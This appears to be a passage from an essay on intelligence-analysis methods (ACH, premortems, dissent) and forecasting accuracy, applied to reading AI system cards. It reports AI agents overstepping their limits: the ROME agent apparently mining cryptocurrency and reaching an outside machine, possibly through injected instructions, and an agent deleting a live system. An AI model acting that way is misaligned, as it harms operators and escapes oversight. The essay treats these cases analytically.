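In 1973 a key assumptions check could have led Israel's analysts to ask what Egypt might do without long-range aircraft.

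In AI companies, "red teaming" usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The older military sense is more useful to someone reading a system card. A red team could draft the paragraph a company would write about a bad test result it hoped few people would notice, then look for similar paragraphs in the real card.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and look for the reasons. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Treating failure as certain may also make it seem more likely than it is, as in Fischhoff's experiments. The exercise is probably better for finding reasons a plan might fail than for estimating how likely failure is.

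Hanauer and Connell count the limited use of structured techniques among the causes of Israel's surprise in 2023, because people who disagreed had no formal way to get their views into the assessment. But Israel's devil's advocate had a formal role, and the generals ignored him too. We can't tell from one failure whether a procedure would have helped. To find out, we need to compare people who used it with similar people who did not.

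### A matrix for the ROME report

ACH, the method Heuer devised, has spread beyond intelligence. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends it, along with devil's advocacy, to people who investigate computer security incidents. Alibaba's engineers had such an incident when the firewall raised its alerts. The standard version of ACH has eight steps:

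1. List the possible explanations. Only one should be able to be true, and together they should cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate each pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The explanation with the smallest total is the most likely.
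6. Check how far the result depends on a few ratings.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

The fifth step is there because a false explanation can have plenty of support, as the belief in an Egyptian exercise did in 1973.

The matrix compares four explanations of the ROME incident: unprompted resource seeking, a security audit that went astray, mining by an intruder or employee, and a mistake the team made in reading or describing its records. The ratings below are one reasonable set, and other readers would choose differently.

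| Evidence | Resource seeking | Audit gone astray | Intruder or employee | Reporting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall flagged traffic that resembled mining | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No prompt asked for mining | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Software classed the passage as AI-written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The alerts coincided with the agent running code, and its logs showed it starting the actions | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
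| The violations recurred over several runs | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| There was a connection to an outside machine | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The paper describes real mining at real expense | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The team later described a simulated miner in an audit task | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Neither account mentions the agent reasoning about money | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Negative ratings only** | **−2** | **−3** | **−3** | **−1** |
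| **All ratings, without the first three rows** | **+2** | **+1** | **+1** | **0** |

The first three rows fit every explanation equally well, so the fourth step removes them. They include the firewall alert, the most dramatic detail in the story, which shows that something was wrong but doesn't help decide what. The fact that the alerts coincided with the agent's own activity is much more useful, because it counts heavily against an intruder and somewhat against a reporting error.

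A reporting error ranks as the most likely explanation under the official rule, but last if positive ratings also count. It ranks first under the official rule because it is so vague that it predicts almost nothing, so almost no evidence can contradict it. A more specific version, such as the team mistaking ordinary traffic for mining, would conflict with more of the evidence and score worse.

The scores in the other columns are also uncertain. An intruder could have worked through the agent by hiding instructions in something it read. In that case the logs would look much as the paper describes, the −2 would become 0, and the intruder explanation would tie for first place. The audit explanation loses three points because the team's later statement doesn't fully match the paper. But that statement was a short social media post that may have left things out, in which case the three points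 count the same doubt three times.

ACH also doesn't account for base rates. In June 2026, three months after the ROME story spread, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of an AI system escaping human control. But they describe an agent at Amazon's cloud division that was assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Agents were therefore already known to go much too far with ordinary tasks. This makes the audit explanation more plausible than unprompted resource seeking before weighing the evidence, though a single example can't show by how much.

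Alibaba's records could probably settle the matter. The prompt for the task would show whether it was an audit. The mining program's settings would show where any coins were to go. An intruder would want them in their own account, whereas a simulation would not need one.

A company does not need to wait for those records before restricting what its training servers can connect to. The precaution would be unnecessary only if there was a reporting error, and even then it would do the company little harm. Which explanation is correct matters much more to someone who wants to cite ROME as evidence that AI systems seek power.

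### What happened when people tested ACH

Most tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been small. In a 1999 study by Folker, ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, studied 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. (A journal published the experiment in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) Participants considered whether a loading error, static electricity or sabotage had caused a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each batch. Half of the participants used an ACH matrix.

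The researchers were looking for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They measured it as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly that person thought the next batch supported it:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No analysis experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Analysis experience | 0.30 | 0.18 |

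The difference was statistically significant only among novices. ACH seemed to help them a great deal but not to help analysts, the people Heuer designed it for. Even the novice result is uncertain, because it compares seven people with five. The significance test also treated each person's nine measurements as though they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

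ACH did make people's mistakes more balanced. When participants read something into neutral evidence, they took it as support for an explanation 61 times out of 78 without ACH and 53 times out of 101 with it. But ACH did not significantly reduce their attachment to their first choice. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on a problem with a known answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, to receive half a day of ACH training either before or after the experiment. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 of the man's traits, and how common each trait was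 in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe a 46 per cent chance and its nearest rival 31 per cent.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
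| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(Some of the untrained analysts left no working that the researchers could check.)

ACH made analysts more thorough, but those who used it did barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, as did those who didn't. One reason is that few of them used the base rates, which were the sizes of the tribes. The 12 facts raised the chance of Conda from 30 to 46 per cent and that of the tiny Acanda tribe from 5 to 8 per cent. Both chances rose by a factor of about one and a half, so an analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes had almost no basis for choosing between the two.

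The groups were too small to rule out a real effect on choosing the right tribe, and the figures are compatible with ACH raising the success rate by about 29 percentage points or lowering it by 24. The probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe are more informative. They were off by an average of 26 points with ACH and 21 without, while random numbers would have been off by 33. On this measure, ACH is unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than about 2 points and may have reduced it by as many as 11.

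Exactly one tribe could be right, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. On average they added up to 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without, although chance could explain this difference. The ACH group was much better at judging how useful each fact was: its judgements had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Yet the ACH users who judged usefulness best gave probabilities that were hardly more accurate than those of other ACH users.

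Later experiments with ACH have also had poor results. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that takes people through Bayes' rule in stages. Neither made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH led them to give probabilities that broke the rules of probability more often. People using ACH tended to count two facts that always occurred together as independent pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The probabilities became much more accurate when the researchers adjusted and averaged them afterwards.

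*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH with evidence given in words such as "likely", which addresses a possible objection from its defenders that real evidence does not come as exact percentages. The 227 participants, all Canadian graduates, also received reports from informants of varying reliability. They judged whether a gang member or a street artist had painted graffiti in each of six cases. The ACH group did no better on any of several tests of coherence, and it rated some evidence that pointed neither way as though it favoured one side. The participants were members of the public using software, and the cases had no correct answers, so the experiment extends the earlier results on coherence but does not test accuracy.

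Martha Whitesmith used a case based on the Iraqi weapons reports to test the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. With its sample size, the test had roughly a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large effect but only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium one, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

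In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to some of 191 law students and gave the others general information about bias. All the students then read about a criminal suspect and chose which further questions to ask. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and the groups' estimates of guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH used its matrix. Because the students showed little bias for ACH to reduce, the study is weak evidence about how the method would affect people who have already made up their minds.

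### Why a careful procedure might not help

In 2018, before most of these results appeared, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock published the main theoretical criticism. They argued that structured techniques treat a bias as though it could go in only one direction. People can be underconfident as well as overconfident, and a technique that counters one error provides no way to tell when it has overcorrected. A reader who is rightly 90 per cent sure of a conclusion might do every exercise faithfully and end up only 60 per cent sure.

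Their other argument concerns random error. ACH divides one large judgment into many small ones that are meant to be more reliable, but nobody had shown that they are. The ROME matrix needs 36 ratings, and the method doesn't define "inconsistent". One person might take it to mean that the evidence would be improbable if the explanation were true, and another that the explanation is improbable given the evidence, and these probabilities can be very different. Dhami and colleagues' results fit this criticism, since only one of the 25 analysts with ACH training applied the rating scale consistently.

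The rule about counting only negative ratings is a separate problem because it leaves out supporting evidence, which should count if it would have been less likely under the other explanations. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan disproves "all swans are white" while no number of white ones can prove it. But Popper's point is about universal laws, and a single awkward fact rarely disproves a claim about what happened on one set of servers. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in Dhami and colleagues' experiment followed the rule, so most seem to have thought that supporting evidence counts too.

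Some of the same researchers later studied 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Without any training in ACH, two-thirds weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. Only about a third of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with nearly all of those who weighed both kinds. Nine people is a very small group, but the result gives no reason to teach analysts to rely on contrary evidence alone.

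Defenders reply that a written matrix has purposes besides accuracy, such as letting a manager see how an analyst reached a conclusion. Heuer also thought it would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed and make the argument less personal. The experiments give some reason to doubt the first benefit, because in 9 of 25 cases the analyst's conclusion did not match the analyst's own matrix. In those cases, a manager who checked the matrix would not have seen the real reasoning.

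Hardly anyone has tested the second benefit, but it is plausible. Two people who disagree about ROME might discover that they differ only on whether an intruder could have acted through the agent. They could then investigate that instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* calls on agencies to test methods in rigorous experiments before teaching them. It says the argument sometimes made for these techniques, that an imperfect method is better than none, is probably wrong. The American government has since paid for some of that testing. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a programme in which four academic teams built software for group reasoning. One system, BARD, helps a group draw a map of causes and effects with a probability for each link, which lets it handle overlapping evidence in a way that ACH can't.

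### Real and assigned disagreement

A group can also improve its judgment by including people who see the matter differently. Some evidence comes from a test of ACH by Convertino and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues summarise. Nine groups of three students used a shared version of the method. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group, but it was stronger where members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study can't show whether the matrix helped, but it does suggest that the mix of beliefs in a group mattered.

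In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a person who sincerely held a minority view led others to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate who had been told to argue for it. This was true even when the others knew that the devil's advocate personally agreed with the assigned position. One likely reason is that people feel they must answer a sincere objection, but can treat an assigned one as a formality and feel open-minded for having listened to it.

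Groups whose members all favour the same option tend to ask for information that supports it. In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that having a member who truly preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

These studies measured ideas and requests for information, but a 2006 experiment led by Schulz-Hardt measured whether groups got the right answer. In it, 135 groups of three chose the best of four job candidates. Each member held different facts, and only a group that pooled them could identify the right candidate. Several people who have each read different AI papers are in a similar position. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong,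 mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

Real dissenters are harder to find than people willing to play devil's advocate, and a group whose members all agree has none to appoint. Real dissenters can also be wrong. A devil's advocate may still be better than having nobody object. In the LessWrong discussion of ROME, real dissenters spoke up without anyone having to recruit them, because the post was public and anyone who doubted it could reply.

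### What a small group can justify using

A full ACH exercise takes four people perhaps two hours, or eight person-hours. Doing it for each of the 33 papers that survive two rounds of screening in the earlier example would take 264 person-hours, so a small group should save it for the few documents where an important decision depends on which explanation is true. For most of the others, it is enough to write down the main alternative explanation and the most important assumption. This takes ten minutes and makes it harder to overlook an alternative, although nobody has shown that it makes people more accurate.

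If a group draws a matrix, it should use it to show the evidence and where members disagree, and leave out the totals. Each row should name the original source so that nobody counts the same evidence twice. Members can estimate a likelihood ratio between each pair of explanations instead of rating consistency. Listing the explanations as rows may also help. ACH lists them as columns, and in an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people who saw that layout were more likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw the explanations as rows.

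Each member should write down a probability for every explanation before and after the discussion, and check each time that the figures add up to 100 per cent. The British analysts whose totals averaged 177 per cent would have caught their mistake this way. A morning may be better spent on a little training in probability than on training in ACH. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* describes one method, which is to sort cases into a tree diagram. Only 53 per cent of analysts always chose the alternative they had themselves rated more probable, but 83 per cent did after brief training. The training made their answers more consistent, which is easier than making them accurate.

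Before publishing a warning, the group should send the draft to someone likely to disagree and ask what evidence would change that person's mind. For the ROME report, this might be a security engineer who has dealt with many mining attacks and suspects an ordinary intruder. If the group can't find such a person in time, it can run a ten-minute premortem instead, in which each member imagines that the warning turned out to be wrong and privately writes down why. The answers are most useful as a list of things to check before publication, and the group should not lower its estimate of the probability that the warning is right just because the list is long.

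## Scored forecasts and indicators chosen in advance

Forecasts made before a document appears are a better check than probabilities a group writes down after reading it, because old beliefs have by then affected the reading. Suppose a reader believes that a company's models cannot yet do research on their own, and the next system card reports that one of them did, on a small project. The reader can easily decide afterwards that the project was trivial and that the card contains about what anyone would have expected. A reader who gave such a report a 10 per cent chance a month earlier can't honestly say they expected it. They may still have good reasons to dismiss the project, but they have to state them. Colleagues can also look up the old figure instead of relying on memory, which misled the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study.

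The forecast has to be precise enough to check. In 1961 American officers put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. Nobody could have scored the forecast afterwards either, because "a fair chance" fits both success and failure.

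### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number f between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is

(f − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

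Suppose two readers forecast whether a company's next system card will report that a model acted outside its sandbox:

| | Forecast | Score if the card reports it | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Second reader | 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

One question says little about who is the better forecaster, since a 20 per cent forecast should precede an event one time in five.

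The score also rewards honesty. If a reader believes the probability is p but states f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is zero only when forecasters state the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 95 per cent to sound decisive, they expect a worse score of about 0.27.

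Published scores are not always comparable. Some organisations add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every figure, and a forecaster who answers easy questions will score well without much skill.

### What makes forecasts more accurate

The best evidence on improving forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so luck cannot explain most of the differences between them. Open-mindedness, intelligence and political knowledge all predicted accuracy.

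Training and teamwork also helped. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of teams over people working alone at about 10 per cent. A 2016 paper by Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years. A 10 per cent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain but larger than anyone has shown for ACH.

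Forecasters who updated their predictions frequently were also more accurate, but this finding is harder to interpret. They chose how often to update, and the most motivated presumably did so most, so motivation may explain some of their accuracy. The tournament also averaged each person's score over the days a question was open, so anyone who updated after important news gained from the news as well as from good judgment. This scoring effect is hardly a problem for readers who want to absorb new documents promptly.

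Averaging forecasts helps because the Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. The two readers' forecasts above, 20 and 70 per cent, have an average of 45 per cent. If the card reports the incident, the average forecast scores about 0.30, while the individual scores average 0.365. If it doesn't, the figures are about 0.20 and 0.265. The gain in both cases is 0.0625, the variance of the two forecasts. The average can still score worse than the better reader, as it does in both cases here, but nobody knows in advance which reader that will be.

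A plain average of forecasts is often too close to 50 per cent. If five people hold different pieces of evidence and each arrives at 70 per cent, someone with all five pieces would usually be more confident than that. Statisticians therefore push combined forecasts away from 50 per cent, and give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and others to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In a 2017 paper, Atanasov and colleagues reported that market prices were more accurate than simple averages, but that team forecasts combined with these adjustments were more accurate than the markets.

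### Scores for real intelligence reports

Tournament players answer clearly worded questions written by somebody else. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts from the working reports of a Canadian intelligence unit, which had expressed its judgments as numerical probabilities. One example gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts determined the outcome in 1,514 cases between 2005 and 2011.

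The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the overall frequency of the forecast events as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent would have made them more accurate, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. This kind of correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they chose the strength of the correction using the same forecasts, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

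This record is much better than the history of surprise attacks suggests, but the analysts largely decided what to forecast, and may have chosen subjects that were easy to forecast. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested that explanation on a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and found no support for it. The reports' key judgments, for example, were as accurate as the rest. Even so, only 2,013 of the forecasts were definite enough to score.

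Researchers have not settled whether prediction markets forecast better than analysts. American intelligence agencies ran an internal market, and in 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that it had been more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The reports mostly lacked numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, pointed out that these analysts' own forecasts had been as accurate as the market, and marginally more accurate after they read the reports. Their estimates of what the reports implied also closely followed their own opinions. The study may therefore have measured how hard it is to infer probabilities from written reports.

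A more recent comparison favours skilled people over a public market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket on 16 American elections. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters stayed ahead whichever way it went. However, the company was scoring its own product, and more than a third of the gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 per cent chance and Polymarket gave 43. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. One correct view of the national mood could explain much of this, so the 16 races count as fewer than 16 independent tests.

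### Choosing indicators

A forecast gives the probability of an observation. To know what the observation would imply about a hypothesis, a reader has to estimate that probability twice, once assuming the hypothesis is true and once assuming it is false. An indicator is an observation for which someone has made both estimates before looking.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI agents already run most of the experiments at some company. The reader estimates a 0.6 probability that the next system card will contain a new section on monitoring the company's own agents if this is true, and 0.1 if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 9. If the section appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent. If it is absent, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, which gives odds of 0.44 to 9, or a probability of about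 5 per cent.

The next table adds two other things the card might contain:

| Content of the card | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New section on monitoring internal agents | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 5% |
| Statement that this is the company's most capable model yet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 10% |
| Admission that staff no longer review most experiments | 0.2 | 0.01 | 69% | 8% |

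The company would make the statement about capability either way, so however dramatic it sounds, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 10 per cent. The admission would be strong evidence, but its absence means little because companies seldom admit such things. In the argument about China, garrison's test for a race to AGI is whether the government takes over computing power, and it has the same weakness. A takeover would nearly settle the question, but the absence of one is only slightly reassuring.

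A list of indicators should include missing signals, because readers rarely notice what a document leaves out. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* compares the Japanese fleet's radio silence in 1941 to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

Filling in both columns beforehand also prevents the reader from treating every possible result as reassuring. The reader expects to find the monitoring section about 15 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1). The two later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 10 per cent, so if finding the section would raise the belief, not finding it must lower it. Someone who takes a card that openly reports problems as proof that the company is responsible, and a card that reports none as proof that there was nothing to report, will feel reassured whatever the card contains. That can't be right,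 but the mistake is hard to see unless both answers are on paper.

In 1973, Israel's analysts were watching for specific signs of war. Copple describes the conception as an informal checklist and reports that Ze'ira watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign. Quiet airfields were good evidence against that kind of war, but the analysts took them as evidence against any war. Sadat's actual plan began with ground forces crossing the canal, and under it the airfields would have been about as quiet as in peacetime.

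### Actions arranged in advance

People may raise their estimate of a danger from 10 to 40 per cent and still argue about what to do until it is too late. A government that can only ignore a report or mobilise for war will usually ignore it. In a 1965 article comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, Roberta Wohlstetter advised governments to prepare a finer range of responses, so that they could match each one to the uncertainty of their information.

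The rule for setting a threshold shows how such a range might work. Suppose that checking what its agents can connect to would cost a company a twentieth of the harm the check would prevent. The check is then worth doing at any probability of harm above about 5 per cent. If delaying a product would cost half as much as the harm, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, the company should therefore do the check but need not delay the product, and it can make both decisions before any evidence arrives.

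Copple draws a similar lesson for military planners. She argues that they should build plans around ambiguous warning, because unmistakable warning may never come. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours of clear notice to call up reserves, and it ordered only a partial call-up on the morning of the attack. At Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft at 7.02 a.m. The officer on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them, without radioing the planes to check. A standing instruction to make that check would have taken almost no effort.

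AI companies have something similar in their safety frameworks, often called "if-then" commitments, under which a company will apply certain precautions if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the level itself, and the company sped up work on safeguards in response. This is close to what Wohlstetter recommended, because the company took limited action on a doubtful result.

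Other commitments leave more room to do nothing. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards at two levels of ability, "High" and "Critical", but lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The version published in February 2026 no longer promises a pause regardless of what competitors do. The companies have a serious argument for this flexibility, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. But if a company can rewrite a promise shortly before keeping it becomes difficult, outsiders can rely on it much less than on a military standing order.

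Somebody must also decide whether the "if" condition has been met, and usually the company does. Scores that are only a lower bound on a model's ability, like those in OpenAI's o1 system card, can leave the model below a threshold it would cross with better prompting. Even people on the same side can disagree about a trigger. Copple sat in on a meeting where American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a plan, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start.

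### Dangers nobody listed, and events too rare to score

Indicators direct attention to dangers someone has already imagined. In December 2025, a sensible list for judging AI agents would have included test scores and reports of deception, but probably not a firewall alert about cryptocurrency mining. A reader using such a list could have read about the alert on page 15 of *Let It Flow* and ticked nothing. Groups that use lists therefore need to leave some reading time for whatever surprises them. Companies can also learn from a published list what outsiders are watching for, which may influence what they put in their cards.

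Vague questions are another problem. Mandel and Barnes could not clearly establish the outcome of about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts they examined. Even Metaculus, a website that specialises in forecasting questions, had to cancel 30 of 327 in a tournament in early 2026. "Will AI agents become harder to control?" is impossible to score. A more specific question, such as "Will this company's next system card report an unauthorised outside connection during training?", can be scored, but the answer will be no if the company reports the connection in a research paper instead, as the ROME team did. A group that had forecast "no" would then record a correct forecast even though it had missed the event.

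The dangers that matter most are also rare, so they produce few scores. If an intelligence unit gives war a 10 per cent chance every six months for ten years, and war breaks out in one of those periods, the unit scores 0.01 nineteen times and 0.81 once. Its average is 0.05, which is better than the Canadian analysts managed. Similarly, if ten unrelated disasters each have a true probability of 5 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them happens, and a reader who said 1 per cent for each will then look more accurate than one who correctly said 5. A group can partly avoid this by scoring forecasts of more common events that should precede a disaster, such as reported test failures, though skill at those may not carry over to the disaster itself.

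### AI forecasting systems

AI systems can now produce forecasts in minutes, and on ordinary questions about the next few months they have roughly caught up with the best people. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best AI "bots" with ten professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the humans in each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
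|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the humans'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the humans did. At −0.26 the shortfall is about 0.3 per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual humans still did better than the bots in the summer, when professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking.

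According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts, but they answered in the last hour and a half, so they may occasionally have had fresher news. The margin of error in spring ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so either side could have had a small real advantage. Using more bots did not produce better forecasts. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08, because an average gets worse when most of the forecasters added to it are worse than those already in it.

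The earlier claim that AI had caught up was weaker. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the institute was extrapolating from human forecasts it had last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, so the test left out much of what makes them accurate. It also suggested that some systems were copying market prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

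Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both of its objections are reasonable. The Metaculus results answer the first, because the professionals there made new forecasts and could confer. The results don't rule out copying, which matters most for questions that no market covers, and a finding buried in a system card usually raises a question of that kind. Good Judgment's example of human superiority is less persuasive. Before an American interest rate decision in September 2025, its superforecasters were certain of a cut, while an AI system briefly dropped below 90 per cent. On a single question, forecasting 90 per cent instead of 100 changes the Brier score by 0.01.

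Competition results support the Metaculus comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, which was still under way. He works with a company that builds one of these systems, but a year earlier he had written that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one system how likely colds were to become half as common by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Agreement among forecasters doesn't make the answer right, but a small group could afford to ask such questions about every important document it reads.

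The systems are less proven on the questions that safety researchers most want answered. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of some outcome. Experts told him that the systems had improved since but were probably still behind top superforecasters. Progress in AI has also surprised both human and AI forecasters. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September, so that forecast's Brier score is about 0.90.

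Alexander also asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was putting money and effort into. They estimated 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He did not accept these estimates, arguing that the systems were not good at forecasting such unusual events and that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust the machines.

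## Organised reading by people and AI systems

A forecast about a company's next system card is useful only if somebody reads the card when it comes out. Most people read what their colleagues are already discussing, so a few documents get thousands of readers and many get almost none. Critics found the paragraph on hidden limits in the Fable 5 card within hours, while the ROME paper got wide attention only after nine weeks. A community that wants to cover the public record has to decide beforehand who will read each document.

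### Dividing up the work

System cards are few enough for people to read in full. If five companies each release six models a year, with a 200-page card for each, reading all thirty at two minutes a page takes 200 hours, or 40 hours a year for each of five readers. There are far too many research papers to read this way, so they need some kind of screening first.

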